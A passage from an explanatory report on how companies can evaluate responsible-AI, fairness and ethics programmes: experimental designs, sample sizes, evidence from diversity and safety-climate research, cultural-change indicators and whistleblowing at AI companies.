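The calculation also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, which is often false in hiring. Suppose the company randomises individual applicants instead of employers. At one employer, 100 people over 50 apply, and 10 would get interviews if the old tool scored them all. Instead, the corrected tool scores 50 and the old tool scores the other 50. Eight people in the corrected half get interviews but only three in the other half do, because applicants with improved scores have taken some of the other half's places. The corrected tool appears to raise the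 interview rate by 10 percentage points (from 6% to 16%), yet older applicants as a group have gained only one interview.

Randomising whole employers avoids most of this competition, but it requires more data. Applicants to the same employer tend to have similar results, so each extra one adds less information. The company has to multiply its sample by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of applicants per employer and *ρ* (rho) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between employers. With 50 applicants per employer and a *ρ* of 0.05, the company needs 3.45 times as many applicants.

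Product teams influence one another, which usually makes a programme's effect look smaller than it is. If engineers who took a course on bias testing share what they learned with untrained teams, those teams also improve, and comparing the two groups understates the course's effect.

A company with one ethics policy and one central team can randomise only parts of its programme, such as which products get a longer review. But if it splits 30 hiring tools into two groups of 15, a few unusual tools could easily determine the result.

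### Staged rollouts

Many programmes can't reach every team or market at once, so a company can choose at random which go first. The hiring company might review ten of its 30 tools in each of three quarters, drawing lots for the order. Until the last ten are reviewed, it can compare the reviewed tools with those still waiting. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

The effect has to appear while some teams are still waiting for review, because those teams are the comparison group. If employers take a year to install a corrected tool, the company will have reviewed all 30 tools before any applicant benefits. The waiting teams also have to behave as they would have without the programme. A team that expects reviewers in the autumn might fix its tool in the summer, which would make the reviews look less effective, or put off a fix it had already planned, which would make them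 look more effective.

A staged rollout is weaker evidence if its order isn't chosen at random. Managers may start with the most cooperative teams, or with the tools that have the worst results, which tend to improve anyway.

### Difference-in-differences

If nobody drew lots, researchers can compare how much two groups changed instead of comparing their final results. This method is called difference-in-differences.

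A hypothetical home-rental website hides guests' first names from hosts in some cities but not in others. It measures the gap in booking success between white and Black guests, in percentage points.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities where the site hid names | 2.7 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| Other cities | 2.7 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Estimated effect | | | −0.7 |

The calculation subtracts one change from the other:

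effect = (1.4 − 2.7) − (2.1 − 2.7) = −0.7

Hiding names therefore reduced the gap by an estimated 0.7 points. The other 0.6 points would probably have disappeared anyway, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the effect look almost twice as large as it was.

The two sets of cities can differ, but the comparison works only if the gap would have changed by the same amount in both had the site done nothing. Researchers call this assumption "parallel trends". They can check whether the gaps moved together in earlier years, but that pattern might not have continued. For example, a new local law against discrimination could narrow the gap in only one set of cities.

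The assumption also depends on whether change is measured in points or as a percentage. Suppose the gap in the other cities had fallen from 5.4 points to 4.2, a fall of 1.2 points or 22%. If the gap would otherwise have fallen by 1.2 points everywhere, hiding names reduced it by only a further 0.1 points, but if it would have fallen by 22% everywhere, the further reduction was 0.7 points. The data can't show which assumption is right, so it is safer to choose comparison cities that start with a similar gap.

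The effect can also spread from one set of cities to the other, because some hosts may own homes in both and start accepting more Black guests everywhere. If these hosts account for 0.2 points of the fall in the other cities, the true effect of hiding names is 0.9 points, and the estimate of 0.7 is too low.

### How many cases a test needs

Even a well-designed test can miss a real effect if it covers too few people. A common rule of thumb gives the number of cases needed in each of two groups:

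*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the typical rate of success and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, both written as decimals. The 16 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of seeing one that is. To meet both, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). Solving for *n* gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

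At a booking success rate of 95%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0475. Detecting a gap of 1.4 percentage points takes 16 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.014², or about 3,900 requests from each group of guests. Detecting a gap of 0.2 points, a seventh of the size, takes 49 times as many, or about 190,000.

Those figures are for detecting a gap. Showing that a programme narrowed a gap takes more data, because it means comparing gaps that are each uncertain estimates. The table uses the same conventions and assumes equal group sizes and independent cases.

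| What the test should detect | Groups | Cases in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap of 1.4 points | 2 | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| A gap of 0.2 points | 2 | 190,000 | 380,000 |
| A 0.7-point narrowing, with random assignment | 4 | 31,000 | 124,000 |
| A 0.7-point narrowing, with difference-in-differences | 8 | 62,000 | 496,000 |
| A harm that falls from 1 in 10,000 people to 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 480,000 | 960,000 |

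With random assignment, the site has to measure four groups of guests to estimate the narrowing, two with the change and two without it. Difference-in-differences measures all four groups twice.

A large platform can collect enough data in weeks to detect a gap of 0.2 points, but a small rental site with 2,000 requests a month would need almost 16 years. If the small site stopped at 1,000 requests per group and found no gap, the margin of error would be about 1.9 points, so the true gap could still be larger than the one Airbnb reported for 2023. Small firms should therefore publish the margin of error and not treat "no significant difference" as evidence that there is no gap.

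Rare harms cause the same difficulty even for large companies. In the last row of the table, there are only about 72 cases of harm among nearly a million people. A company can instead measure an earlier, more common event, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice in reply to test questions, but then it must assume that fewer dangerous answers lead to less harm. Several small firms could also pool their results if they made the same change and measured its effect in the same way.

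### How seldom anyone runs such tests

Companies run randomised tests of changes to their products. Facebook tested its form for reporting bullying this way, and Instagram held back a set of safety changes from some users. There is much less published research on the reviews, checklists and courses that are supposed to lead to such changes.

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools, including software, checklists and documentation templates. Most of the evaluations were small, qualitative studies of how easily people could use the tools. Few assessed effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal link between using a tool and getting the desired result.

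Berman and colleagues give the example of a template for documenting datasets. A usability study tests whether engineers can fill it in, while an effectiveness study tests whether it reduces the misuse of data. A template could be easy to fill in without reducing misuse. Berman and colleagues looked only at public documents, so companies may have better unpublished evidence, but outsiders can't use it when deciding which tool to adopt.

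A larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It covered 161 studies of people who build or manage AI at companies. Researchers conducted interviews in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants, and surveys in 28. Only two studies included controlled experiments. The review left out research that did not involve industry practitioners, so it doesn't count tests that companies run on their users. It also stopped collecting papers in August 2025.

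Deng and colleagues do not say which two studies they mean. The two are probably Karen Boyd's test of datasheets and a test of a tool called Farsight, since both are on their list and randomly assigned practitioners.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers a problem with several ethical faults. In it, a jewellery chain wanted to use face recognition to spot repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour, and about 89% of the faces in the sample data appeared to be white. Boyd also gave 11 of the engineers, chosen at random, a datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Boyd then asked all 23 to think aloud for about 25 minutes.

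Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 15% of the time. In the interviews afterwards, which ended with a direct question about ethical or legal problems, the other eight engineers without a datasheet also raised an issue. The datasheet may therefore have prompted engineers to mention concerns earlier without teaching them anything new.

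*Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that suggests possible harms while someone writes instructions for a language model. The researchers recruited 42 people at Google and randomly assigned 14 each to Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and a document combining existing guides. Participants listed possible harms from an email summariser without help, practised with their assigned tool on a different product, and then listed harms from an article summariser without help.

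Participants listed an average of 2.42 more harms after using Farsight than before, and 3.00 more after using Farsight Lite. Those who used the existing guides listed 0.14 fewer. The significance tests compare each group with its own starting point, which makes less use of the random assignment than comparing the groups directly. But the differences from the existing-guides group are large, at about 2.6 harms for Farsight and 3.1 for Farsight Lite.

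The extra harms were not, on average, more likely or more severe. Seven raters judged this without knowing which tool each participant had used, but their agreement was low, at 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The final task also came minutes after the practice, so the study can't show whether the benefit lasts.

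Neither experiment followed a real product to see whether anyone fixed a problem. Some newer studies are even smaller. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) examines a tool that uses AI to help people invent test scenarios, detect failures and write reports. Its second study included four industry practitioners, all working at or with the same e-commerce platform. They can explain how such a tool would fit into their work, but four people are too few to measure how much it improves an audit.

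### Evidence from diversity programmes and a code of ethics

The evidence is stronger for companies' workforce diversity programmes, because US employers have reported the sex and race of their staff to the government for decades. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined these reports for 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had introduced seven common diversity measures.

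| Approach | Measures | What followed in management |
|---|---|---|
| Make someone responsible | Affirmative-action plans, diversity committees, diversity managers | The broadest increases in diversity |
| Reduce isolation | Networking and mentoring | Modest increases |
| Reduce managers' bias | Diversity training, rating managers on diversity | Little or no increase |

Overall, the measures benefited white women most, then Black women, and Black men least. Training, ratings, networking and mentoring all worked better at workplaces that had also made someone responsible for results.

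Kalev and colleagues had yearly data, so they could see what changed after employers adopted each measure and account for other measures in place at the same time. But employers chose their own measures, so a company that appointed a diversity manager may have had leaders who had already decided to promote more women and might have done so without the appointment. The government's category of "management" also includes quite junior managers, so the study doesn't show whether anyone reached the most senior jobs.

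In a later trial, published in 2019, Edward Chang, Katherine Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned 3,016 employees of a global organisation to either a one-hour online course on bias or a course on an unrelated subject. They tracked the employees' decisions at work for up to 20 weeks. The bias course improved attitudes among groups that had been less supportive of women, but did not change their behaviour. It changed some behaviour among groups that were already strongly supportive.

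The trial is good evidence that a single short course does little to change the people it most needs to reach, but it can't rule out benefits from longer courses or from training combined with other measures. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020), a review of research on four kinds of measure, therefore looks at the measures' design features as well as their broad categories.

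Technology companies could test combinations of measures themselves. A company could randomly choose half of its product teams to take a course on bias testing, then randomly choose half of all the teams to have a manager responsible for the results. That would create four groups: teams with both, neither, only the course, or only the manager. The company could then see whether the course works better when someone is responsible for the results, as the workforce data suggest. Deng and colleagues also recommend studying how different parts of a programme work together.

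One study has directly tested written rules with software developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant to guide decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company and respond to 11 dilemmas. They showed a randomly chosen half the ACM code and said the company's culture was based on it. They told the other half only that the company had strong ethical standards.

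Seeing the code made no significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. In one dilemma, a developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive to work on it at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who had not.

The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 52 people per group and opinion evenly divided, the smallest detectable difference is about 28 percentage points by the rule of thumb. If the code persuaded one developer in ten to decide differently, the study would probably have missed it. Participants were also answering questions about imaginary situations, where doing the right thing required no sacrifice.

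One dilemma in McNamara and colleagues' study resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to cheat in emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would build the cheating software, and students who didn't mention it were more willing to. Knowing about a real scandal may influence people more than reading a code of ethics does. But the researchers did not choose at random which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

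### Objections to testing

The most serious objection to using a comparison group is that its members go without protection. If a company believes that a safeguard prevents discrimination, it is hard to justify withholding it from half its users to measure the benefit. The objection is decisive when a fault is known and serious. When the hiring company discovers that an update marks down everyone with a gap in their work history, it should correct the fault for every applicant immediately, even though this leaves it without a comparison group.

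Many safeguards are not certain to work. The evidence on diversity training shows that a popular, well-meant measure can achieve little, and an ineffective safeguard also does harm if it replaces a better one. A company can reduce the potential harm of a test by comparing two safeguards instead of one safeguard with none. If it can't introduce a safeguard for everyone at once, it can choose the order at random, so that nobody waits longer than necessary. It should also decide in advance what result would end the test early, and have someone outside the product team watch for it.

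Another objection is that AI products change too fast. By the time a company finishes a year-long trial of a review process, it might have replaced both the product and the process. Short tests of common outcomes avoid this problem but miss slow effects. To measure those, a company can keep a small random group of users on the older design for several months, as Instagram did, but only if the older design is safe enough.

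Results from one company may also not apply to another. Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education, where schools differ at least as much as technology companies do. The US Department of Education runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which assesses the quality of studies on teaching methods so that schools can compare them. A similar clearinghouse for responsible-technology programmes would need many more studies than now exist. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that too narrow a focus on evaluation could discourage new ideas.

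People may also disagree about which outcome matters. Berman and colleagues point out that many goals of responsible AI have no accepted measure and that the meaning of fairness is disputed. Random assignment shows whether the programme changed a chosen measure, but it can't settle which measure to choose. For example, a programme could narrow the absolute gap between two groups and leave the relative gap unchanged.

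Companies can measure several outcomes, including some that affected people have chosen. But a company that tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the programme affects none of them (1 − 0.95^20). It could then publicise only the outcome that appeared to improve. Companies can prevent this by publishing their main outcome and method of analysis before the test begins, and reporting all the results afterwards.

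### When there is no comparison group

Sometimes everybody gets the change on the same day, or the programme is a single policy that covers the whole company. The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for cases like these. It asks whether the programme probably helped to produce a result, and evaluators carry it out in six steps:

1. State the causal question and how certain the answer needs to be.
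2. Set out how the programme should lead to the result, what has to go right along the way and what else could explain the result.
3. Gather the existing evidence on each link and each rival explanation.
4. Write an account of the programme's contribution and identify its weak points.
5. Look for new evidence on those points.
6. Revise the account.

Suppose the hiring company corrected all its tools overnight, and interviews for older applicants later rose from 10 to 13 per 100. To test whether its programme caused the rise, the company would begin with its results chain. Review records could show whether reviewers found the fault before the product teams corrected it, or whether a customer had already reported it. Software logs could show which employers installed the corrected version and when. If interviews had started to rise three months before the correction, a labour shortage would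 become a more likely explanation.

Software also allows an unusually direct check, because the company can run the old version of a tool on this year's applications and see whom it would have recommended. Suppose the corrected version recommends 180 of every 1,000 older applicants, and the old version would have recommended only 120 of those 180. If recruiters interviewed ten of the other 60, the correction probably helped some of those ten get an interview.

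Even then, the company can't conclude that the correction produced ten extra interviews, because the old version shows only what the software would have recommended. Without the correction, recruiters might still have found some of those applicants themselves, or interviewed other people over 50 instead.

Contribution analysis is also easy to abuse. The people who ran a programme know the most about it and have the most to gain from a favourable account, and almost any improvement will fit a flexible enough account. An evaluator should therefore write down beforehand what evidence would count against the programme, and give someone with no stake in it the records needed to argue for the other explanations.

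## Indicators of cultural change

A company that is waiting for the results of a year-long trial, or can't run one, can look for earlier signs that its programme is working. Before older applicants get more interviews, someone at the hiring company has to make a different decision. For example, an engineer might report a fault, or a manager might postpone a launch to fix it. Such decisions can change within weeks, and a labour shortage affects them less than it affects interview rates. A cultural-change indicator measures whether staff and managers are deciding differently, on the assumption that the company will then treat people outside it better.

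### Attitudes, behaviour and consequences

| Type of indicator | Examples at the hiring company | Where the figures come from | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | Share of staff who would feel safe reporting a biased tool | Staff surveys | Staff give the answer they think managers want |
| Behaviour | Number of concerns, who raises them, time taken to respond | Reporting systems | Managers encourage trivial reports or close serious ones unread |
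| Consequences | Launches delayed, changed or stopped; effects on managers' pay and promotion | Launch and pay records | Managers credit the programme with a delay that had another cause |

Consequences, such as a postponed launch, are the hardest indicators to fake because they cost money and leave traces in records that the programme's staff don't control, such as sales forecasts and customers' contracts. Survey answers are easier to fake because ticking "strongly agree" costs nothing. A manager whose product is already three weeks late can still blame the delay on the fairness review. The company can guard against this by having reviewers write down the changes they want before anyone sets a new launch date, then checking whether the released version includes them.

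A company's sacrifice may be real and still not help anyone. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* that a company's decision to hold back an AI system doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes if another company fills the gap.

### Shift's indicators

The most detailed set of indicators is *Leadership & Governance Indicators of a Rights-Respecting Culture* (2020), by Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the UN Guiding Principles. It lists 22 practices, 10 for a company's board and 12 for its senior leaders, which cover four features of a company's culture: authentic commitment, accountability, empathy and learning. One practice is for the board to request an analysis of the root causes whenever the company severely affects someone's human rights. Another is for leaders to praise decisions that advance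 human rights and criticise those that don't.

Shift concentrates on leaders because their behaviour strongly influences what happens in a company, whereas codes of conduct and organisation charts describe what should happen. The indicators are questions to investigate and have no pass marks, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same board. Companies also choose which indicators to use, so they can pick the flattering ones. Shift partly addresses this by pairing each indicator with others that test its assumptions.

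One indicator is whether top managers' bonuses give "reasonable weight" to human rights. Suppose a product manager at the hiring company can earn a £20,000 bonus, of which 60% depends on launching on time and 5% on treating applicants fairly. Delaying a launch to fix a biased tool would cost the manager £12,000 and earn at most £1,000. The company could truthfully announce that fairness now affects bonuses, although the manager would still have a strong reason to launch on time. Shift acknowledges it may be hard to tell how much human rights count when they conflict with financial targets, and recommends also checking whether the board challenges incentives that encourage harmful behaviour.

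### Maturity models

A maturity model describes stages of development, which an organisation can use to judge how far it has progressed. A human-rights model published by the Government of Canada (2012) has an "initiated" level, at which leaders commit to changing the culture and staff begin to collect basic figures. At the "defined" level, the organisation has put its policies into practice and set up a process for discrimination complaints. In 2023, Microsoft researchers published a model for responsible AI with 24 dimensions and five levels, from "latent" to "leading".

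These models can help a new team plan its work, but their scores are weak evidence of change because many of the steps describe effort and organisations often assess themselves. Averages can also hide the most important weakness. If the hiring company gives itself 5 out of 5 for policy, 5 for training and 1 for changing products after a review, it gets a respectable average of 3.7 even though its programme rarely changes a product.

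### Feedback forms and internal discussions

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) proposes taking measurements from engineers' ordinary work. The institute wrote it for a US commission on AI and national security, so it concerns government agencies, but a company could use the same methods.

Many engineering teams already fill in forms about working practices such as testing and releasing software. The institute would add questions about responsible AI to find out how many projects apply it and how thoroughly. Between surveys, software would analyse the tone and content of internal discussion forums to see whether staff were talking about the subject. The institute argues that this would detect changes that infrequent surveys miss.

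The proposal mentions the privacy of people who post on the forums but doesn't explain how to protect it. Removing names may not be enough in a small team, where colleagues can recognise each other's opinions. Staff who know that software is reading their posts may also move to private messages, and the forum would then look more positive because the critics had left. Tone is also a poor measure of cultural change, because an engineer who writes "this tool is unfair and we shouldn't release it" has posted a negative message of exactly the kind the programme should encourage. A voluntary survey that reports results only for large groups would collect less information but give staff less reason to hide their views.

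The institute also suggests measuring how quickly an organisation detects and deals with ethical problems, an idea it borrows from engineers who keep websites running. The result depends on when timing starts. The hiring company's faulty update marked applicants down for eight months, but if engineers fixed it two days after someone reported it, the response time measured from the report would be two days. Averages can also mislead. If the company closes 80 minor concerns in two days each and ten serious ones in 200 days each, the median is two days and the mean is 24.

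### One indicator, from question to interpretation

One of Shift's indicators is whether leaders encourage staff to raise concerns about the company's effects on colleagues or outsiders. Shift suggests asking whether staff trust the reporting channels and whether any concern has led to a new practice. The evidence would come from records of concerns and the action taken, staff surveys, and confidential conversations with people who have spoken up.

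Suppose staff at the hiring company report 40 concerns about its tools in one year and 90 in the next, each about a different, genuine fault. As with applicants' complaints, the count depends on two things:

concerns = faults × share of faults that staff report

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if the tools got worse | Year 2, if staff spoke up more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 400 | 900 | 300 |
| Share reported | 10% | 10% | 30% |
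| Concerns | 40 | 90 | 90 |

The same rise could therefore mean either that the tools have more than twice as many faults, or that they have fewer faults and the culture has improved. To find out which, the company has independent testers examine a random selection of tools each year without seeing the staff reports. In year 1 they find 50 faults, of which staff had reported five (10%). In year 2 they find 40, of which staff had reported 12 (30%). Dividing the number of concerns by these shares gives an estimated 400 faults in year 1 and 300 in year 2, which supports the second explanation.

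This method, which ecologists also use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, assumes that staff are no more likely to report faults that testers find than faults that testers miss. If both groups mainly notice obvious faults, the true number of faults is higher than the estimate. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 10% and 30% only about 2% of the time. But because the numbers are small, the total number of faults in year 2 could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 500. The company can say that its staff are speaking up more, but not that its tools have fewer faults.

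Nurses' reporting can be more complete where the workplace culture is better. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, under-reporting was 23% lower among nurses who rated their workplace's attention to safety one standard deviation higher. It was 56% more common among nurses who were unsure of the procedure or thought there was none, while safety training made no clear difference. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found a similar pattern in US companies' hotline records, where more internal reports were associated with fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. AIWI (2025), a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has cited evidence of this kind in its campaign for better reporting systems. Neither result shows that encouraging reports prevents harm, because well-run organisations may simply do both.

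The hiring company should also look at who raises the concerns. If 75 of the 90 came from the programme's own reviewers, the rise might show only that they had more tools to review. A fall would be equally ambiguous. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns that large rewards from the US Department of Justice may make it harder for companies to persuade employees to report misconduct internally. Internal reports could then fall even though just as many people were speaking up.

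Managers' responses may matter more than how many people speak up. *Senior leaders can make listening more effective for safer, higher performing workplaces*, published by the British rail-safety body RSSB, describes Mark Noort's study of cockpit recordings from 172 fatal aviation incidents. People failed to raise safety issues in only 5% of the recordings, but they spoke up less as an incident went on, especially when others weren't listening. The study can't show how much listening would have helped, because it doesn't compare these flights with ones that ended safely. But it suggests that a company should record what happened after each concern, and whether the person who raised it ever raised another.

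### How well safety climate predicts injuries

Researchers have tested the link between culture and harm most thoroughly in workplaces such as factories and hospitals. They measure safety climate, which is how employees perceive their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, report the correlation between safety climate and injuries. A negative correlation means that a better climate went with fewer injuries.

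| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Results combined | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues, 2009 | One person's view of the climate and accidents or injuries | 27 | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues, 2009 | A group's shared view and accidents or injuries | 13 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues, 2010 | Earlier injuries and a group's later view | 10 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues, 2010 | A group's view and later injuries | 11 | −0.24 |

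Christian and colleagues covered 90 studies and found that a group's shared view of workplace safety was more closely related to injuries than one person's view. But they combined studies that counted injuries before the safety climate survey with studies that counted them afterwards. A correlation with past injuries may arise because workers lost confidence in their workplace's safety after an accident. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a recent study of Ethiopian construction workers, has the same weakness because it measured everything at one time.

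*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) compared how well safety climate predicts later injuries with how well injuries predict a group's later view of the climate. Injuries were the slightly better predictor, although the researchers call the difference very small. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found a stronger relation between climate and later injuries, but it combined individual and group views of the climate. Climate and injuries therefore probably influence each other.

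A correlation of −0.24 means that climate accounts for about 6% of the variation in later injuries between groups. A climate survey is therefore a useful warning sign, but far too weak a predictor to replace counting injuries. The relation also varied so much between studies that it may not exist in some settings. Climate surveys predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, so an old survey is a poor guide to current risk.

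Workers' views of managers' commitment to safety predicted later injuries more reliably, with a correlation of −0.30. Their views of safety procedures and communication did not predict fewer injuries, though only four studies examined each. These results give some support to Shift's focus on leaders.

Beus and colleagues also found that many surveys wrongly included questions about how dangerous the job was, which made the link between culture and injuries look stronger. Firefighters have a dangerous job even if their managers take every precaution. A technology company would make the same mistake if it asked staff how risky their product was and treated the answers as a measure of culture.

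The true relation between climate and injuries may be stronger than these figures show. Employees may leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries unreported, according to a US government audit that Beus and colleagues cite. If employees report a larger share of injuries where the climate is good, those workplaces will look more dangerous, compared with others, than they are.

### What carries over to technology companies

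Technology companies can also usefully ask about managers' commitment, compare whole teams and repeat the survey regularly. The size of the correlation is much less likely to carry over, because in most of these studies the injured people were the employees themselves. A factory worker has a personal reason to follow safety rules and usually finds out when a colleague is hurt. But an engineer at the hiring company loses nothing when a tool wrongly rejects an applicant, and may never hear about it.

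The harm is therefore less likely to correct a false impression of the culture. Factory workers may rate their workplace's safety lower after an accident, but the hiring company's staff could have kept rating its culture as excellent during the eight-month fault.

There are also more steps between culture and effect. Christian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between individuals' views of the climate and safe behaviour, and one of −0.31 between safe behaviour and accidents. If climate affects accidents only through behaviour, the expected correlation between climate and accidents is the product of the two:

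0.49 × (−0.31) ≈ −0.15

This is nearly the same as the −0.14 they found for individuals. At the hiring company, culture can affect interviews only through the engineers, their tools, the employers who install those tools and the recruiters. If each of these four links had a correlation of 0.5, culture and interviews would correlate at only about 0.06.

Safety climate can matter to outsiders. Beus et al. (2019) note that people have blamed poor safety climates for the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Both disasters killed workers, and the second also polluted the sea. But investigators who already know about a disaster are likely to find faults in the culture that preceded it. In both cases, the same accident endangered workers and outsiders, whereas a hiring tool that harms outsiders rarely endangers the company's own workers.

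### What is known about AI companies

AI companies have published very little data of this kind. *Call on AI companies*, a 2025 campaign post from AIWI, found that only one of the six companies it examined, OpenAI, had published its whistleblowing policy, and only after public pressure. No major AI company published figures on how well its whistleblowing system worked, and some insiders didn't know about the internal channels or didn't trust them. One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

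Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Anthropic later decided to publish its whistleblowing policy. It also reports that OpenAI's reporting channels run through the company's legal team, which would have to defend the company against a complaint. A published policy is only an output. AIWI rates companies on whether outsiders can read their policies, and says its ratings don't measure whether the whistleblowing systems work.

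The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) assessed the content of policies at eight companies. Three received full marks for protecting staff who report breaches of the company's own safety commitments, and the other five received none. All eight scored zero for training staff and for having outsiders certify the system. Some of the zeros may be due to companies publishing little about their policies. In the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which collects companies' own survey answers, four companies said they protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. Those answers describe the companies' rules, and staff may still be afraid to report.

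Evidence from staff is less reassuring but hard to interpret. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. People may take such fears to a journalist because their managers ignored them, or because they want governments to act as well, even though their managers listened. Outsiders can't tell which without figures on concerns raised internally and what became of them.

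AIWI has designed a survey of insiders about what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. It uses several checks to exclude people who don't work in the industry. The survey is more independent than a company's own, but the people who volunteer may be those with the strongest complaints.

### Checking culture against outcomes

Cultural-change indicators fail in much the same ways as the measures they are meant to improve on. Staff may answer a survey to please their managers, especially if they doubt that it is anonymous. A team that assesses its own maturity has a reason to find progress each year. Managers whose bonuses depend on the number of concerns raised can ask everyone to submit one before the deadline.

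A real improvement in culture can leave affected people no better off, for example if recruiters still pass over the older applicants whom corrected hiring tools recommend. A company should check its culture measures against an outcome that its staff don't report themselves, such as interview rates by age. It should measure culture first and outcomes afterwards, so that a scandal doesn't lower both figures and create a misleading correlation.

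A single company may have too few teams for this check. By the usual statistical conventions, it would need about 134 teams to detect a correlation of 0.24, the strength of the link between safety climate and later injuries (ignoring the sign). With 30 teams, it could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.5 or more. If the true correlation were 0.06, detecting it would take about 2,000 teams, so several companies would have to pool their data.

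Until someone does this, a company can at least compare the two sets of figures. If staff surveys improve for two years but the gap in interviews stays the same, the interview figures are the better guide to how applicants are faring. The next step would be to find where in the results chain the improvement stopped.
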